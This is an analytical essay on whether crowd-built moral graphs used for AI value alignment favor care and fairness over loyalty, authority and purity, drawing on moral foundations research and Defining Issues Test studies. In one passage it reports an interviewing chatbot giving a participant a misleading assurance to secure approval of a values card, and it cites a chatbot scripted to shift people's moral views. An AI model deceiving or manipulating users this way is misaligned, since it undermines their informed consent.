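# Testing whether moral graphs favor care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity

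## What a moral graph records, and what a drift in it would be

A moral graph is a network of values. Each point is a short written description of what people care about when they make a choice. An arrow between two points records that a crowd judged the second value wiser than the first in a particular kind of situation. The first moral graph appeared in October 2023, in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a report on a trial that OpenAI funded. The Institute, which studies how to align AI with human values, wanted the public to have a say in how a chatbot handles contentious questions. A developer could take the values at the heads of the arrows and train a language model to act on them.

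Because of that intended use, the direction of the arrows matters. Moral psychologists commonly sort moral concerns into five kinds (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and American liberals and conservatives weight them differently. If the arrows of a moral graph ran mostly from loyalty, authority and purity to care and fairness, training on the graph would build that lean into the model. People would reasonably ask whether the participants had learned something or one political side had simply prevailed. Testing for such a lean requires first defining what an arrow is and what counts as a lean.

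### From an interview to an arrow

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the fullest account of the procedure, which its designers call Moral Graph Elicitation. A participant picks a question that someone might ask ChatGPT and tells an interviewing chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People usually begin with a rule, a goal or a slogan. To get something more concrete, the chatbot may ask what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, what good thing the rule protects, when they last lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. The aim is to find criteria that matter to the participant for their own sake. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant where you can catch up with a close friend, you will want one that is open and allows some intimacy, but only the wish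 for intimacy reflects what you value.

The model uses the answers to write a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. One participant in the trial replied to a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion by writing that the girl would be committing murder. Several exchanges later, the model offered a card called "Religious Adherence". It listed situations where the user's beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, and the consequences of departing from them. The participant accepted the card, but only for conversations with fellow Christians. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

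Different people often express much the same value, so the system merges duplicates before any voting. It searches a pool of accepted cards for those with wording closest to each new card. A language model then checks whether a person following one card would attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other, at roughly the same level of detail. When it finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of a new one and rates how well it fits. In a later check, 95% felt that their merged card represented them well.

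The arrows come from a further step, in which a language model groups cards that could plausibly be lesser and wiser versions of one another. For a pair of these cards, it writes an upgrade story, told by someone who used to live by one value and has moved to the other. Before writing the story, the model works out step by step what both values were really about, what the narrator came to understand about the first, and how each item on the old card looks in light of the new one. The system then selects three stories close to each rater's own value, and the rater votes on whether the person in each story became wiser.

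Klingefjord and colleagues say a person considers value B "wiser" than value A in some context if, having learned to choose by B, they no longer need A in that context, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it with other important things. A change of priorities does not qualify. In the trial's parenting scenario, participants found neither igniting a child's curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment better than the other. These are different goods, and somebody who moved from one to the other would have undergone what the paper calls a "shift in focus". A footnote acknowledges that the way the stories are crafted makes raters more likely to follow this definition when they vote but does not guarantee it.

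If the votes on a pair pass an agreement rule, the pair becomes an edge, which also records the context in which raters judged it, such as "When motivation is an issue". Klingefjord and colleagues formally define an edge as a single user's judgment, but elsewhere in the same paper they use the word for the agreed result of many judgments. This report calls a single judgment a vote and the agreed result an edge.

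The last step picks the winning values using PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It gives a value a high score when arrows reach it from other high-scoring values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the design post that preceded the trial in August 2023, gives an example in which Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. It may then be fair to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too, since she already trusts Betty's judgment on the matter.

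The winning values are therefore a poor guide to the general direction of the arrows. In the abortion scenario, "Informed Autonomy", the card most often produced by women with experience of the question, rose to the top of the PageRank order as more votes came in, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. One or two well-placed arrows can put a value at the top of its part of the graph, so testing whether the graph favors some kinds of values over others requires counting the arrows.

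### The trial of 2023, and two accounts of its rules

The trial had 500 participants, a sample that matched the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They chose among three scenarios: the abortion question, a parent whose ten-year-old son would not do his homework, and a user who asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 edges.

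Those figures limit how much evidence supports each edge. Five hundred people with three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 per edge if every vote went to a pair that became an edge. Some votes went to pairs that didn't, so the real average is lower. The votes may also be unevenly spread, because the system matched stories to each rater's own concerns. Even with 15 votes, eight make a majority, so a single edge is weak evidence, and a claim about direction has to rest on many edges taken together.

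The two published accounts differ on how edges were accepted. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, raters could answer yes, no or not sure, and a majority was enough. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's trial report, raters could call the change an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or say they were unsure. The rule in that report was also stricter. Most voters had to agree on the direction, and the team threw out any edge that a substantial minority thought should run the opposite way or whose answers were too spread out, as measured by entropy.

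The rules can give different results for the same edge. In an invented example, fifteen raters judge a story. Eight see an increase in wisdom, three see an unrelated concern, three are unsure and one sees a decrease. A majority rule would keep the edge, and so would the limit on opposed votes, since only one rater would reverse the arrow. But a tight limit on spread would remove it, because the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of raters giving each answer, is 1.67 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four possible answers. The actual thresholds are in the authors' code.

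The counts also differ. In the trial report, 71 potential edges had enough votes to be considered, and the team dropped 2 because raters disagreed about direction. The later paper reports 100 edges, with about 4% of value conflicts left unresolved. It may describe a later version of the graph built under a looser rule, but neither account reconciles the figures.

The answers offered to raters limit what an arrow can show. If the options are yes, no and not sure, a "no" might mean that the person in the story became less wise, or only that the change made them neither wiser nor less wise. It therefore can't count as a vote for the reverse arrow, and an arrow can run only in the direction in which the language model happened to write the story. The four-answer version at least lets a rater say that this direction is wrong.

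Dropping contested pairs also means that if Republicans and Democrats strongly disagreed about a pair of values, that pair is the most likely to be missing from the finished graph. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's design post, the designers predicted that groups voting to protect their own interests would produce cycles (closed loops of arrows), and proposed to unwind the edges involved. The trial produced one small cycle, whose edges the team ignored. With so few removals, the effect on this graph was probably slight, but it could be considerable in a larger graph on more divisive questions.

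### Five foundations in two groups

The five kinds of moral concern come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek turned into survey questions in 2009. In *ValueGraph*'s (2026) summary, care is the tendency to form emotional bonds and feel distress at others' suffering. Fairness is rooted in reciprocity and covers justice, equity, proportionality and autonomy. Loyalty is attachment to one's group or community, including patriotism and self-sacrifice. Authority is respect for leadership, hierarchy, tradition and established social structures. Purity, which many authors call sanctity, is the inclination to avoid contamination, and people often connect it with religious ideals of moral elevation.

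*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) illustrates the categories with social media posts. For example, heartbreak over children separated from their families at the border expresses care, and a call for equal access to healthcare expresses fairness. Standing with the troops expresses loyalty, respecting one's elders expresses authority, and defending marriage as sacred expresses sanctity.

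Moral foundations theory groups care and fairness as the individualizing foundations because they protect the individual. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which protect groups such as families, institutions and tribes. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Graham and colleagues proposed this structure, and that liberals value the two individualizing foundations more strongly while conservatives value all five more equally.

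Skórski notes that most people endorse care and fairness highly, and that people who endorse the binding foundations can also praise the individualizing ones, so we can't assume that care and fairness belong to liberals. A conservative could vote that someone became wiser by moving from a loyalty value to a care value without betraying their own morality. We therefore can't tell from an arrow into care alone whose morality it expresses.

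### Drift, exactly

Label each value in the graph as binding if it rests mainly on loyalty, authority or purity, as individualizing if it rests mainly on care or fairness, and as neither if it does not fit. A cross-group edge joins a binding value and an individualizing value, in either direction. Let n be the number of cross-group edges and k the number of those that run from the binding value to the individualizing one. Then

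drift = k/n − b

where b is a baseline, the share one would expect to run that way if raters had no tendency in either direction. A positive figure means an excess of arrows toward care and fairness, and a negative figure means an excess toward loyalty, authority and purity. Edges within a group do not enter the calculation, and neither do edges that touch an unlabeled value.

A figure for drift can't be interpreted without its baseline. In an invented graph of 100 edges, 24 are cross-group, and 17 of those 24 (71%) run toward the individualizing value. The drift is 21 percentage points against a baseline of one half, which assumes that raters had as many chances to endorse a move in one direction as in the other. But if the language model wrote 70% of its cross-group stories with the care or fairness value as the happy ending, raters who said yes to everything would have produced nearly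 the same share, and the drift against that baseline is only about one percentage point.

Drift here is a property of a finished set of arrows, not a change over time. The upgrade stories suggest otherwise because each describes a person who used to think one thing and now thinks another, but that person is fictional. The raters judged the stories in a single sitting, and nobody measured their values before and after. A graph could therefore show a large drift even if no participant had changed their mind. It could also show no drift for a population whose values had changed a lot over a decade.

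### Two moves that fall outside the count

One of the trial's edges, from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", shows why the definition has to be this narrow. The first card lists examples of discipline, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it and the sense of achievement that follows. The second lists moments when a person's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide someone toward their passions. Discipline falls under authority, but curiosity does not fall under care, fairness or any other foundation, so this is not a cross-group edge and adds nothing to k or n. A reader who knows that the scenario concerns a disobedient son will still be tempted to count it as a liberal victory over authority.

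Even its starting point is doubtful, because the story that raters read doesn't involve a parent, a child or obedience. The narrator had pushed themselves through routines until they were exhausted, then discovered while chatting with a friend about astronomy that interest motivated them more than forcing themselves did. Raters who approved of that story were comparing self-discipline with enthusiasm, and it is hard to see respect for hierarchy in either.

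The other example starts from "Religious Adherence", the card of the participant who had called abortion murder. Klingefjord and colleagues place it in the graph's religion branch, where the winning value is "Faith-anchored Personal Growth". They do not specify whether one arrow or a chain of several joins the two cards. Under the winning card, ChatGPT should consider the individual's relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Both values are religious and would ordinarily count as purity values, perhaps with some loyalty or authority. On that labeling, the move stays within the binding group and does not count as drift, although it clearly goes from the demands of a shared creed toward the conscience of one believer.

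Another reader could score the arrow as a clear case of drift. The definition of fairness in *ValueGraph* includes autonomy, so someone who applied it to the second card might decide that personal conscience is mainly a matter of autonomy, and therefore counts as fairness and as individualizing. Skórski describes fairness as an emphasis on social justice, which leaves much less room for that reading. How to fix labels before anybody looks at the arrows is a separate problem, but "individualizing" here has to keep its technical sense of resting mainly on care or fairness, which a value can fail to do even if it is about an individual.

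Under the narrow count, a graph could contain many edges like these two, and so move steadily from obedience toward self-direction, yet still show a drift of zero. A careful study would report such edges in two separate tallies, one for arrows from the binding group to a value in neither group and one for arrows that stay within the binding group but turn toward the individual. Adding them to k would make it harder to tell whether the graph favors care and fairness.

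### What the released data can answer

The materials for a test seem at least partly public. The Meaning Alignment Institute released a visual explorer for the graph with its trial report, along with open data about participants, their experience and their contributions. Its repository holds an export of the graph and a schema for reading it, and the prompts that generated the stories are also public. The team could also link votes to party. In a footnote, it describes searching its data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values and then both judged the same third value wiser, which it offers as evidence of agreement between the parties.

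It is unclear from the published accounts whether the public export preserves the link between each vote and the voter's party, which any comparison of Republicans with Democrats would need. It is also unclear whether the export keeps the stories that raters turned down, along with the direction in which the model wrote each one. No published study appears to have tested this or any other moral graph for a drift between the foundations. Someone with only the finished edges could label the cards and count k and n in an afternoon or two, but could not calculate the baseline b, because it depends on the stories that never became edges.

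## The case that the edges record learning both parties share

If the count showed a clear drift toward care and fairness, the designers of the moral graph would not have to treat it as a fault. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the graph as a map of moral learning. They reject averaging people's values, or picking those that the most diverse groups accept, because either method would choose "the fat middle of wisdom" and discard what people have learned.

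A map of learning need not be balanced. If seventeenth-century physicists had voted on theories of motion, the arrows would eventually have run from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's, and nobody would now call that bias. The designers draw on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang to argue that moral change can resemble scientific progress in this way.

### Taylor on judging the move

Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that we can often judge a move from moral view X to view Y without proving Y right and X wrong from premises that both sides must accept. He thinks we often look for the wrong kind of argument when we want such a proof. The move is a gain if we can give a convincing account of it as an advance in understanding and can't give an equally convincing account of the move back. Taylor is replying to the common view that argument can't settle moral disputes.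 A standard example is abortion, where some people find it obvious that a fetus is not a person, others find it obvious that it is a human life, and neither side can persuade the other.

The new view may explain why the old one kept failing, as the idea of inertia explained why Aristotelians had struggled to say what keeps a cannonball moving. It may succeed in a way that people who hold the old view can't dismiss. Or people may move to the new view by correcting a mistake. Taylor's example is Pete, who screams at his parents and treats his younger siblings arrogantly. He half-consciously believes that the family owes him more as the eldest child, and he resents not getting it. Once he puts this belief into words, he can't accept it. Pete is confident that he has grown morally because he knows that he changed by clearing up a confusion.

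The upgrade stories follow the same pattern. Klingefjord and colleagues borrow Taylor's term "epistemic gain" for a move to a new value that addresses an error or omission in the earlier one. Half of their definition of "wiser" is based on this idea, and it describes a person who no longer needs value A because value B has clarified what was important about A. This claims only that B is better than A. Another value may be better still, and nobody has to say what is ultimately right.

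Taylor's historical examples fit the suspected drift. He discusses a mid-eighteenth-century execution at which the authorities tortured a man condemned for parricide, a crime that then included an attack on the king. People at the time thought pain mattered, but they also thought that punishment had to undo the crime and restore an order that society shared with the cosmos, and a terrible crime called for a great deal of pain. When belief in that cosmic order collapsed, no competing consideration outranked reducing suffering. Taylor does not use the language of moral foundations, but he is recognizably describing a move from authority and purity to care. He gives a similar account of the changed status of women. If he is right, a graph that showed no drift on such questions would be incomplete.

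He also concedes that universal respect has almost certainly led us to lose some goods that belonged to more enclosed ways of life, and he acknowledges the danger of ethnocentrism. A conservative might add that loyalty and reverence are among the goods lost.

Pete's case also differs from an edge because Pete recognized his own confusion, while in an upgrade story the language model invents the narrator's. A rater who votes yes agrees that this narrator became wiser, which doesn't mean that everyone who holds the narrator's first value is confused in the same way. For example, someone may value discipline without ever having worn themselves out with routines.

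### Chang on values that contain other values

The other half of the definition covers conflicts in which neither value is a mistake. Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, asks how we can weigh considerations as different as cost, taste and healthfulness and still conclude that one dish is best overall. She proposes that "all things considered" stands in for a more comprehensive value, often one without a name, that includes the competing considerations as parts and determines how much each one counts.

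In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang describes a philosophy department choosing between Aye, who is original but knows little history, and Bea, who is unoriginal but knows slightly more history. The department should choose Aye, because both qualities are part of philosophical talent, and a lot of originality matters more to it than a little extra knowledge of history. Chang sees no good reason to treat moral conflicts differently. A runner who is about to win a marathon sees a stranger drowning and ought to stop. She argues that a larger, nameless value includes both the stranger's life and the runner's victory and determines their relative importance.

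Chang presents this as a view to take seriously but doesn't claim to have proved it. Her main opponents hold that values determine their own relative weights, perhaps together with circumstances or principles. Even if Chang is wrong about some conflicts, the moral graph requires only that people can sometimes find a value that does justice to two others.

Her account seems to conflict with the idea that a person "no longer needs" the earlier value, because someone who hires for philosophical talent still cares about originality. The phrase has to mean that the person no longer needs to consult the earlier value separately, because the new one already takes it into account.

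A moral graph can show a drift away from authority even when the winning value still includes authority and the participants are content with it. In an invented parenting case, one participant's card is about upholding a parent's authority and another's is about comforting an upset child. Both approve of moving to a third card, about setting firm limits gently. If the labelers decide that the third card rests mainly on care, the arrow from authority counts toward drift. The arrow from comfort doesn't count, because it stays within the individualizing group.

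Chang also argues that the weights depend on circumstances. Teaching ability counts for more at a teaching college than at a research university, even when the two candidates are the same. The edges of a moral graph are tied to contexts for a similar reason. A drift in the advice a chatbot gives a stranger could therefore be a real finding about wisdom in that role but show little about what a soldier owes a comrade.

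### What the trial found

If the edges record learning that both parties share, raters should rarely dispute their direction. The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only 2 of its 71 candidate edges over disputed direction, which is fair evidence that Republicans and Democrats did not regularly judge the same pairs in opposite ways. If they had, a substantial minority would have voted against the edge's direction on those pairs, and many more edges would have been dropped.

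This count could still have missed disagreement that raters expressed less directly. Raters who disliked a story could call the change unrelated or say they were unsure, and the Institute didn't report how many edges it removed for having answers that were too spread out. It also didn't report how many of the 71 edges joined a binding value to an individualizing one. If only six did, the two edges it dropped could have been a third of them.

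The graph also contained only one small cycle, but a graph with so few edges has little room for cycles. If its 100 edges join 100 different pairs among 85 values, the graph has at least 16 independent loops (100 − 85 + 1), ignoring the direction of the edges. If coin tosses set the directions, a loop of three edges becomes a cycle one time in four, and a loop of five does so one time in sixteen. Sixteen separate triangles would then give four cycles on average, and sixteen separate five-edge loops would give one. So a single cycle is strong evidence of a coherent order only if the loops were short. Even a graph with no cycles could result from one party outvoting the other on every pair.

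The Institute's most direct evidence on party comes from a search for cases in which a Republican who had chosen value A and a Democrat who had chosen value B both judged a third value, C, to be wiser. It reports "many instances", although that is hard to interpret without knowing how many would occur by chance. These cases fit Chang's account well, since C could be the value that does justice to both A and B.

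However, the Republican in such a case approved the move from A to C, and the Democrat approved the move from B to C after reading a different story. The search therefore doesn't show that Democrats would endorse the Republican's move, or that Republicans would endorse the Democrat's. If A is an authority value and C is a care value, the Republican's vote is the informative one, because it comes from someone who started on the binding side.

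Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether the interview had alienated people with strong political commitments. They had a language model rate each participant's first message from 1 to 5 for ideology, based on slogans, strong judgments about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. They sorted the messages into three groups and compared each group's average answer to the survey question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you ..." People whose first messages were very ideological were as satisfied as the rest. According to the Institute, Republicans endorsed their values more strongly than Democrats did.

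This counts against the suspicion that the chatbot was turning conservatives' views into liberal ones they didn't recognize. But people's satisfaction with a card depends on what they think it is for. The participant who wrote the "Religious Adherence" card at first refused to approve it, saying they could not encourage others to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the process was about how ChatGPT should interact with that participant specifically, although the Institute wanted to train one model for everybody. The participant then accepted the card, but only for fellow Christians. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but in this case the approval followed a misleading assurance.

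### What 89% of participants agreed to

In Taylor's account, people who held the earlier value are best placed to recognize a gain. The trial's most quoted figure appears to come from asking them. After the graph was complete, participants saw their own value beside two neighboring values, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. When asked, 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position.

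In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this result differently, writing that they asked people with a "less wise value" whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases these people did. But they refer back to the question about fair position, which is a different question. A candidate who comes second can think the count was fair and still believe the voters chose the wrong person. The value shown as wiser was also only a neighbor, which might be several steps short of the winner.

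Other summaries describe the figure differently again. The paper's abstract reports that 89% thought the final graph was fair, although participants had judged only one value's place in it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares all three original authors, reports that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair.

The question as asked still produced a useful result. Most people accepted their value's place after seeing what others had ranked above it, though they might well have resented it. But an overall figure can hide a dissatisfied minority. Suppose that 100 of the 500 participants held binding values and 50 of them objected, along with 5 of the other 400. With 55 objectors, the headline figure would still be 89%. To support the claim of shared learning, the figure would need to be broken down by party and by the kind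 of value each person held, and the question would have to be the one in the appendix.

### Telling learning from mere change

People can also sincerely endorse a new value without having learned anything. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed a script to nudge people toward a preset judgment, and the effects lasted. A defender of the graph therefore needs a way to tell moral learning from successful persuasion.

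Edelman and colleagues argue that a plain ranking of preferences can't distinguish progress from arbitrary change. If a society stops accepting slavery, its ranking of options changes, but nothing in the ranking shows that the change was an improvement. They propose "thick models of value", which also represent what values are and how one can justify another. Such a model should separate a change that a person would endorse on further reflection from a deterioration caused by pressure or manipulation.

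Edelman and colleagues return to Taylor and Chang to distinguish better changes from worse ones. A new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, respect for the person you are talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. A critic of an arrow from loyalty to care can therefore ask what mistake the loyal person was making, or what the new value does for loyalty that the old one didn't. If there is no good answer, the arrow records only a change of priorities, however people voted. But Edelman and colleagues also list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is giving genuine moral help or subtly manipulating someone.

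Votes can test the claim of shared learning. If moving from a loyalty value to a care value corrects a real mistake, Republicans and Democrats should both be able to see that, though they needn't agree equally often. In an invented example, 30 raters from each party judge the same story, and 24 Democrats and 19 Republicans say the person became wiser. That fits the prediction if both figures are above the baseline. If instead 26 Democrats and 11 Republicans say so, the story still wins 37 of 60 votes and could become an edge under a majority rule, but most Republicans have not endorsed the move. Over many shared stories, the drift should run in the same direction in both parties.

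## The case that the edges record a liberal direction

Many political psychologists would expect liberals and conservatives to judge such stories differently, since liberals favor care and fairness while conservatives spread their concern more evenly across care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Raters can only use their own sense of what matters to judge whether someone became wiser, so liberals will tend to approve of moves toward care and fairness. A wisdom scale that ranks those values higher will therefore also favor liberal morality.

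This can happen even when everyone votes sincerely. A liberal may believe that someone who moved from obedience to compassion learned something, while a conservative may think that person lost something. The liberal may still be right. The claim is only that the arrows reflect who voted, so a different mix of voters would have produced different arrows.

### How far apart the two sides are

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how relevant various concerns are to their moral judgments. Graham, Haidt and Nosek found the expected pattern in large American and British samples in 2009. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas and colleagues, 2021) later pooled 89 samples with 33,804 participants, along with data from another 192,870 people who had taken the questionnaire on YourMorals.org. The basic differences held up, though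 the link between foundations and politics differed between White and Black respondents, and between countries. The effects in the website's data also looked inflated. Kivikangas and colleagues link this partly to the visitors' interest in politics and suggest that self-selection may be responsible. The gap in a trial that recruits a cross-section of the public should therefore be smaller than the gap in the website's data.

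Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, reports correlations between political identity and each moral foundation, drawing on 46 studies and 96,851 people. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that people further to the right score higher. The correlations were −.15 for care, −.24 for fairness, .28 for loyalty, .39 for authority and .36 for purity. Castilla-Estévez describes them as quite similar to those Kivikangas and colleagues obtained from mostly American samples.

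These are modest differences between overlapping groups. If politics and foundation scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .39 means that about 63% of the more conservative half of the population would score above the median on authority, compared with 37% of the more liberal half. For care, the figures would be about 45% and 55%. Many conservatives care a great deal about suffering, and liberals and conservatives differ more over authority and purity than over care.

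The gap also depends on what "conservative" means. Castilla-Estévez recounts that Kivikangas and colleagues found the binding foundations correlate more strongly with social than with economic conservatism. Someone who votes Republican because of taxes may have moral priorities similar to a Democratic neighbor's. The 2023 trial balanced its sample by political affiliation, so comparing its Republicans and Democrats would probably show a smaller gap than comparing people who call themselves very conservative and very liberal.

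### Why relative priority matters

In an upgrade story, the rater compares two values, and a raw questionnaire score is a poor guide to how anyone will do that. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 5, a liberal gives 3.6 each to care and fairness, 2.4 to loyalty, and 2.2 each to authority and purity, while a conservative gives 4.2 to all five. The conservative has the higher raw score for care, but only the liberal clearly favors care over authority.

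Researchers can bring this out by subtracting each person's own average from each of that person's scores:

centered score for a foundation = raw score − average of the person's five raw scores

Subtracting the liberal's average of 2.8 changes care to +0.8 and authority to −0.6. The conservative's scores all become zero. The subtraction removes a general tendency to score high or low, but it leaves the gap between any two foundations unchanged because the same number comes off both. The liberal's care score is 1.4 points above authority both before and after. This gap is what should influence a vote on a story about moving from authority to care.

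*Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that used this method. Pedro Costa and Paulo Moreira gave the questionnaire to 425 Portuguese adults, recruited by having participants invite others. On centered scores, liberals strongly favored care and fairness, while conservatives favored loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan takes this to mean that conservatives place the group's cohesion above the individual's welfare.

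A difference in centered scores between the two sides isn't enough to support that conclusion. Centered scores always add up to zero, so a group that weighs all five foundations equally will look low on care and high on authority when compared with a group that favors care. The invented conservative above has higher centered scores than the liberal on all three binding foundations, yet doesn't prefer any of them to care. Showing that conservatives rank authority above care requires comparing the two scores within the conservative group. In a moral graph, conservatives who weigh the foundations evenly should produce no drift, but conservatives who rank the binding foundations first should produce arrows that run the other way.

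Costa and Moreira also sorted people by their whole pattern of answers. About 38% scored high on care and fairness and low on the rest, and these people were the most likely to be liberal. Another 26% scored high on everything and tended to be religious and traditionally conservative. A further 20% scored low on everything, yet tended to identify with the right. The last two groups both have fairly flat profiles, so on this account neither should strongly affect which way the arrows point.

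Figures from an American sample suggest that "evenly" may be too strong. Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition*, surveyed 225 students at New York University. On average, the students gave care and fairness 3.66 and the binding foundations 2.78, a gap of 0.88. Conservatism correlated at .37 with the binding score and at −.15 with the care and fairness score. Combining these figures with the spread of the scores gives a correlation of about .41 between conservatism and a narrower gap, and a straight-line estimate that the gap shrinks by 0.37 for each standard deviation toward conservatism. On this estimate, even students two standard deviations more conservative than average would put care and fairness slightly ahead.

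Few students at New York University are likely to be that conservative, so this extrapolates beyond most of the data. The size of the gap also depends on how the items are worded. Almost everyone will agree that cruelty is bad, but an item about obedience could be worded to get as much agreement or far less. The questionnaire is therefore better for showing that liberals and conservatives differ than for showing whether conservatives themselves prefer some values to others.

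### An earlier scale of moral progress

Psychologists had a similar argument about an earlier attempt to rank moral outlooks. Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral development proceeds through six stages, grouped into three levels. At the lowest level, people judge an action by the rewards and punishments it brings. At the conventional level they follow the norms of their group, and at the postconventional level they apply universal ideas of fairness and justice. The fourth stage, the higher of the two conventional ones, centers on law and order. Kohlberg regarded the step from there to the postconventional level, roughly a move from authority to fairness, as an advance.

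Kohlberg relied on long interviews. In the 1970s James Rest developed a quicker measure, the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and lists twelve considerations after each. Test-takers rate the considerations and rank the most important. Their P score is the percentage of their choices that reflect postconventional reasoning.

Conservatives tended to score lower on the test. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, cite a review of 37 statistically significant associations between the test and liberal attitudes, mostly correlations between .40 and .60. Including only significant results will overstate the typical correlation. Researchers disagreed about what the link meant, though few disputed that it existed. Rest and his colleagues thought that people who reason at a higher level tend to find liberal positions more appealing.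 The psychologists Emler, Renwick and Malone replied in 1983 that, among adults, "moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing".

### Answering as a radical would

Emler, Renwick and Malone tested their view by having students take the test twice, once as themselves and once as they imagined a radical or a conservative would answer. Kohlberg's theory holds that people can't understand reasoning above their own stage, so it predicts that they can lower their scores by pretending but not raise them. If the test measures politics, however, a conservative should be able to score higher by answering as a radical would. Conservative students did raise their scores this way, and the researchers concluded that these students had been able to give the "advanced" answers all along but had preferred others.

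In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) repeated the exercise in a different political culture with 75 politically active students and graduates. Markoulis also interpreted the results as support for Emler's view, but noted that the instructions might have affected the pattern of answers.

*The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes a further series of experiments by the American researchers Fisher and Sweeney. In the first, 112 accounting students took the DIT normally and then, two weeks later, retook it as either an "extremely conservative" or an "extremely liberal" person. Scores fell in the conservative role and rose in the liberal one. A repetition with 137 students gave much the same result.

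In their third experiment, which involved no role-playing, Fisher and Sweeney gave 221 students either the standard instructions or a version that asked them to identify the statements designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment. Under the standard instructions, liberals scored well above moderates and conservatives. Under the new ones, conservatives scored higher and liberals somewhat lower than their counterparts given the standard instructions, and the political gap disappeared. The difference among liberals was only weakly significant (p < .10). Fisher and Sweeney concluded that people normally choose statements that suit their politics. A conservative may understand a postconventional argument but reject it because it sounds liberal, and a liberal may choose it for the same reason without fully understanding it.

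Test-takers' politics affected their answers much more when they were asked which considerations mattered to them than when they were asked which ones the test's designers regard as most advanced. The worry about a moral graph is very similar. Raters are asked whether the person in an upgrade story became wiser, but they may answer by saying which of the two values they prefer.

### Evidence on the other side

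Other experiments support Kohlberg. According to Bernardi and colleagues, McGeorge asked people in 1975 to "fake good" or "fake bad" on the test, and found that they could lower their scores but not raise them. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau found that Chinese junior high school students could not raise their scores by pretending to have high principles of justice.

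These results conflict with Emler's less than they seem to. People who try to look good follow their own idea of what is good, and for a conservative that may well include respect for the law. A conservative who is told to answer like a radical has a different standard to follow. Averaging over all participants can also hide opposite shifts, such as those of the conservatives and liberals in Fisher and Sweeney's third experiment. Hau's participants were much younger than the students in the other studies, and some may not have understood the more advanced statements.

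Bean, Bernardi and Massey (2001), in *DIT scores and political ideology*, challenged the finding more directly by repeating the role-playing experiment with 98 accounting students. They found no significant difference between liberals' and conservatives' initial scores, and no significant change when students played a role. In the 2004 paper, Bernardi and colleagues tested another 115 students and again did not reproduce Fisher and Sweeney's findings. They attribute the difference to Fisher and Sweeney's seven-point political scale, which counted only the middle point as moderate.

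The criticism of the scale is reasonable, but it can't explain all of the results. Fisher and Sweeney assigned the roles at random, so sorting students badly by politics would not by itself make scores rise in one role and fall in the other. The failed replication is a stronger objection, but dividing its 98 students by politics and role leaves about eleven in each group, too few to detect anything but a large change. The effect of role-playing is probably real, but its size seems to vary from one group of students to another.

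The test's defenders also questioned what role-playing could prove. In *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) responded to a later study by Emler and others. They accepted that people's scores change when they approach the test with a different mindset, but argued that this is no direct evidence of whether the test is valid when people answer as themselves. Conservatives who can imitate a radical recognize which answers a radical would choose, but they may be going by the answers' political slant without following the reasoning.

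Narvaez and colleagues tried to show instead that the test measures something beyond politics. They surveyed 96 members of two churches in the same Minnesota neighborhood, one liberal and one conservative, and measured their political identity, religious beliefs and P scores. They used all three to predict opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and gay rights. The combined measure correlated at .79 with those opinions and predicted them better than any one of the three alone. They reasoned that if P scores were merely another measure of political identity, combining the two should add little.

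But they measured political identity with a single five-point question, which is imprecise. A second test with many more items could therefore improve the prediction even if it measured only politics. The defenders have better evidence in the hundreds of studies that Narvaez and colleagues cite, which link higher scores to age, education and moral understanding. Political identity alone doesn't easily explain why a person's score would rise as they grow up.

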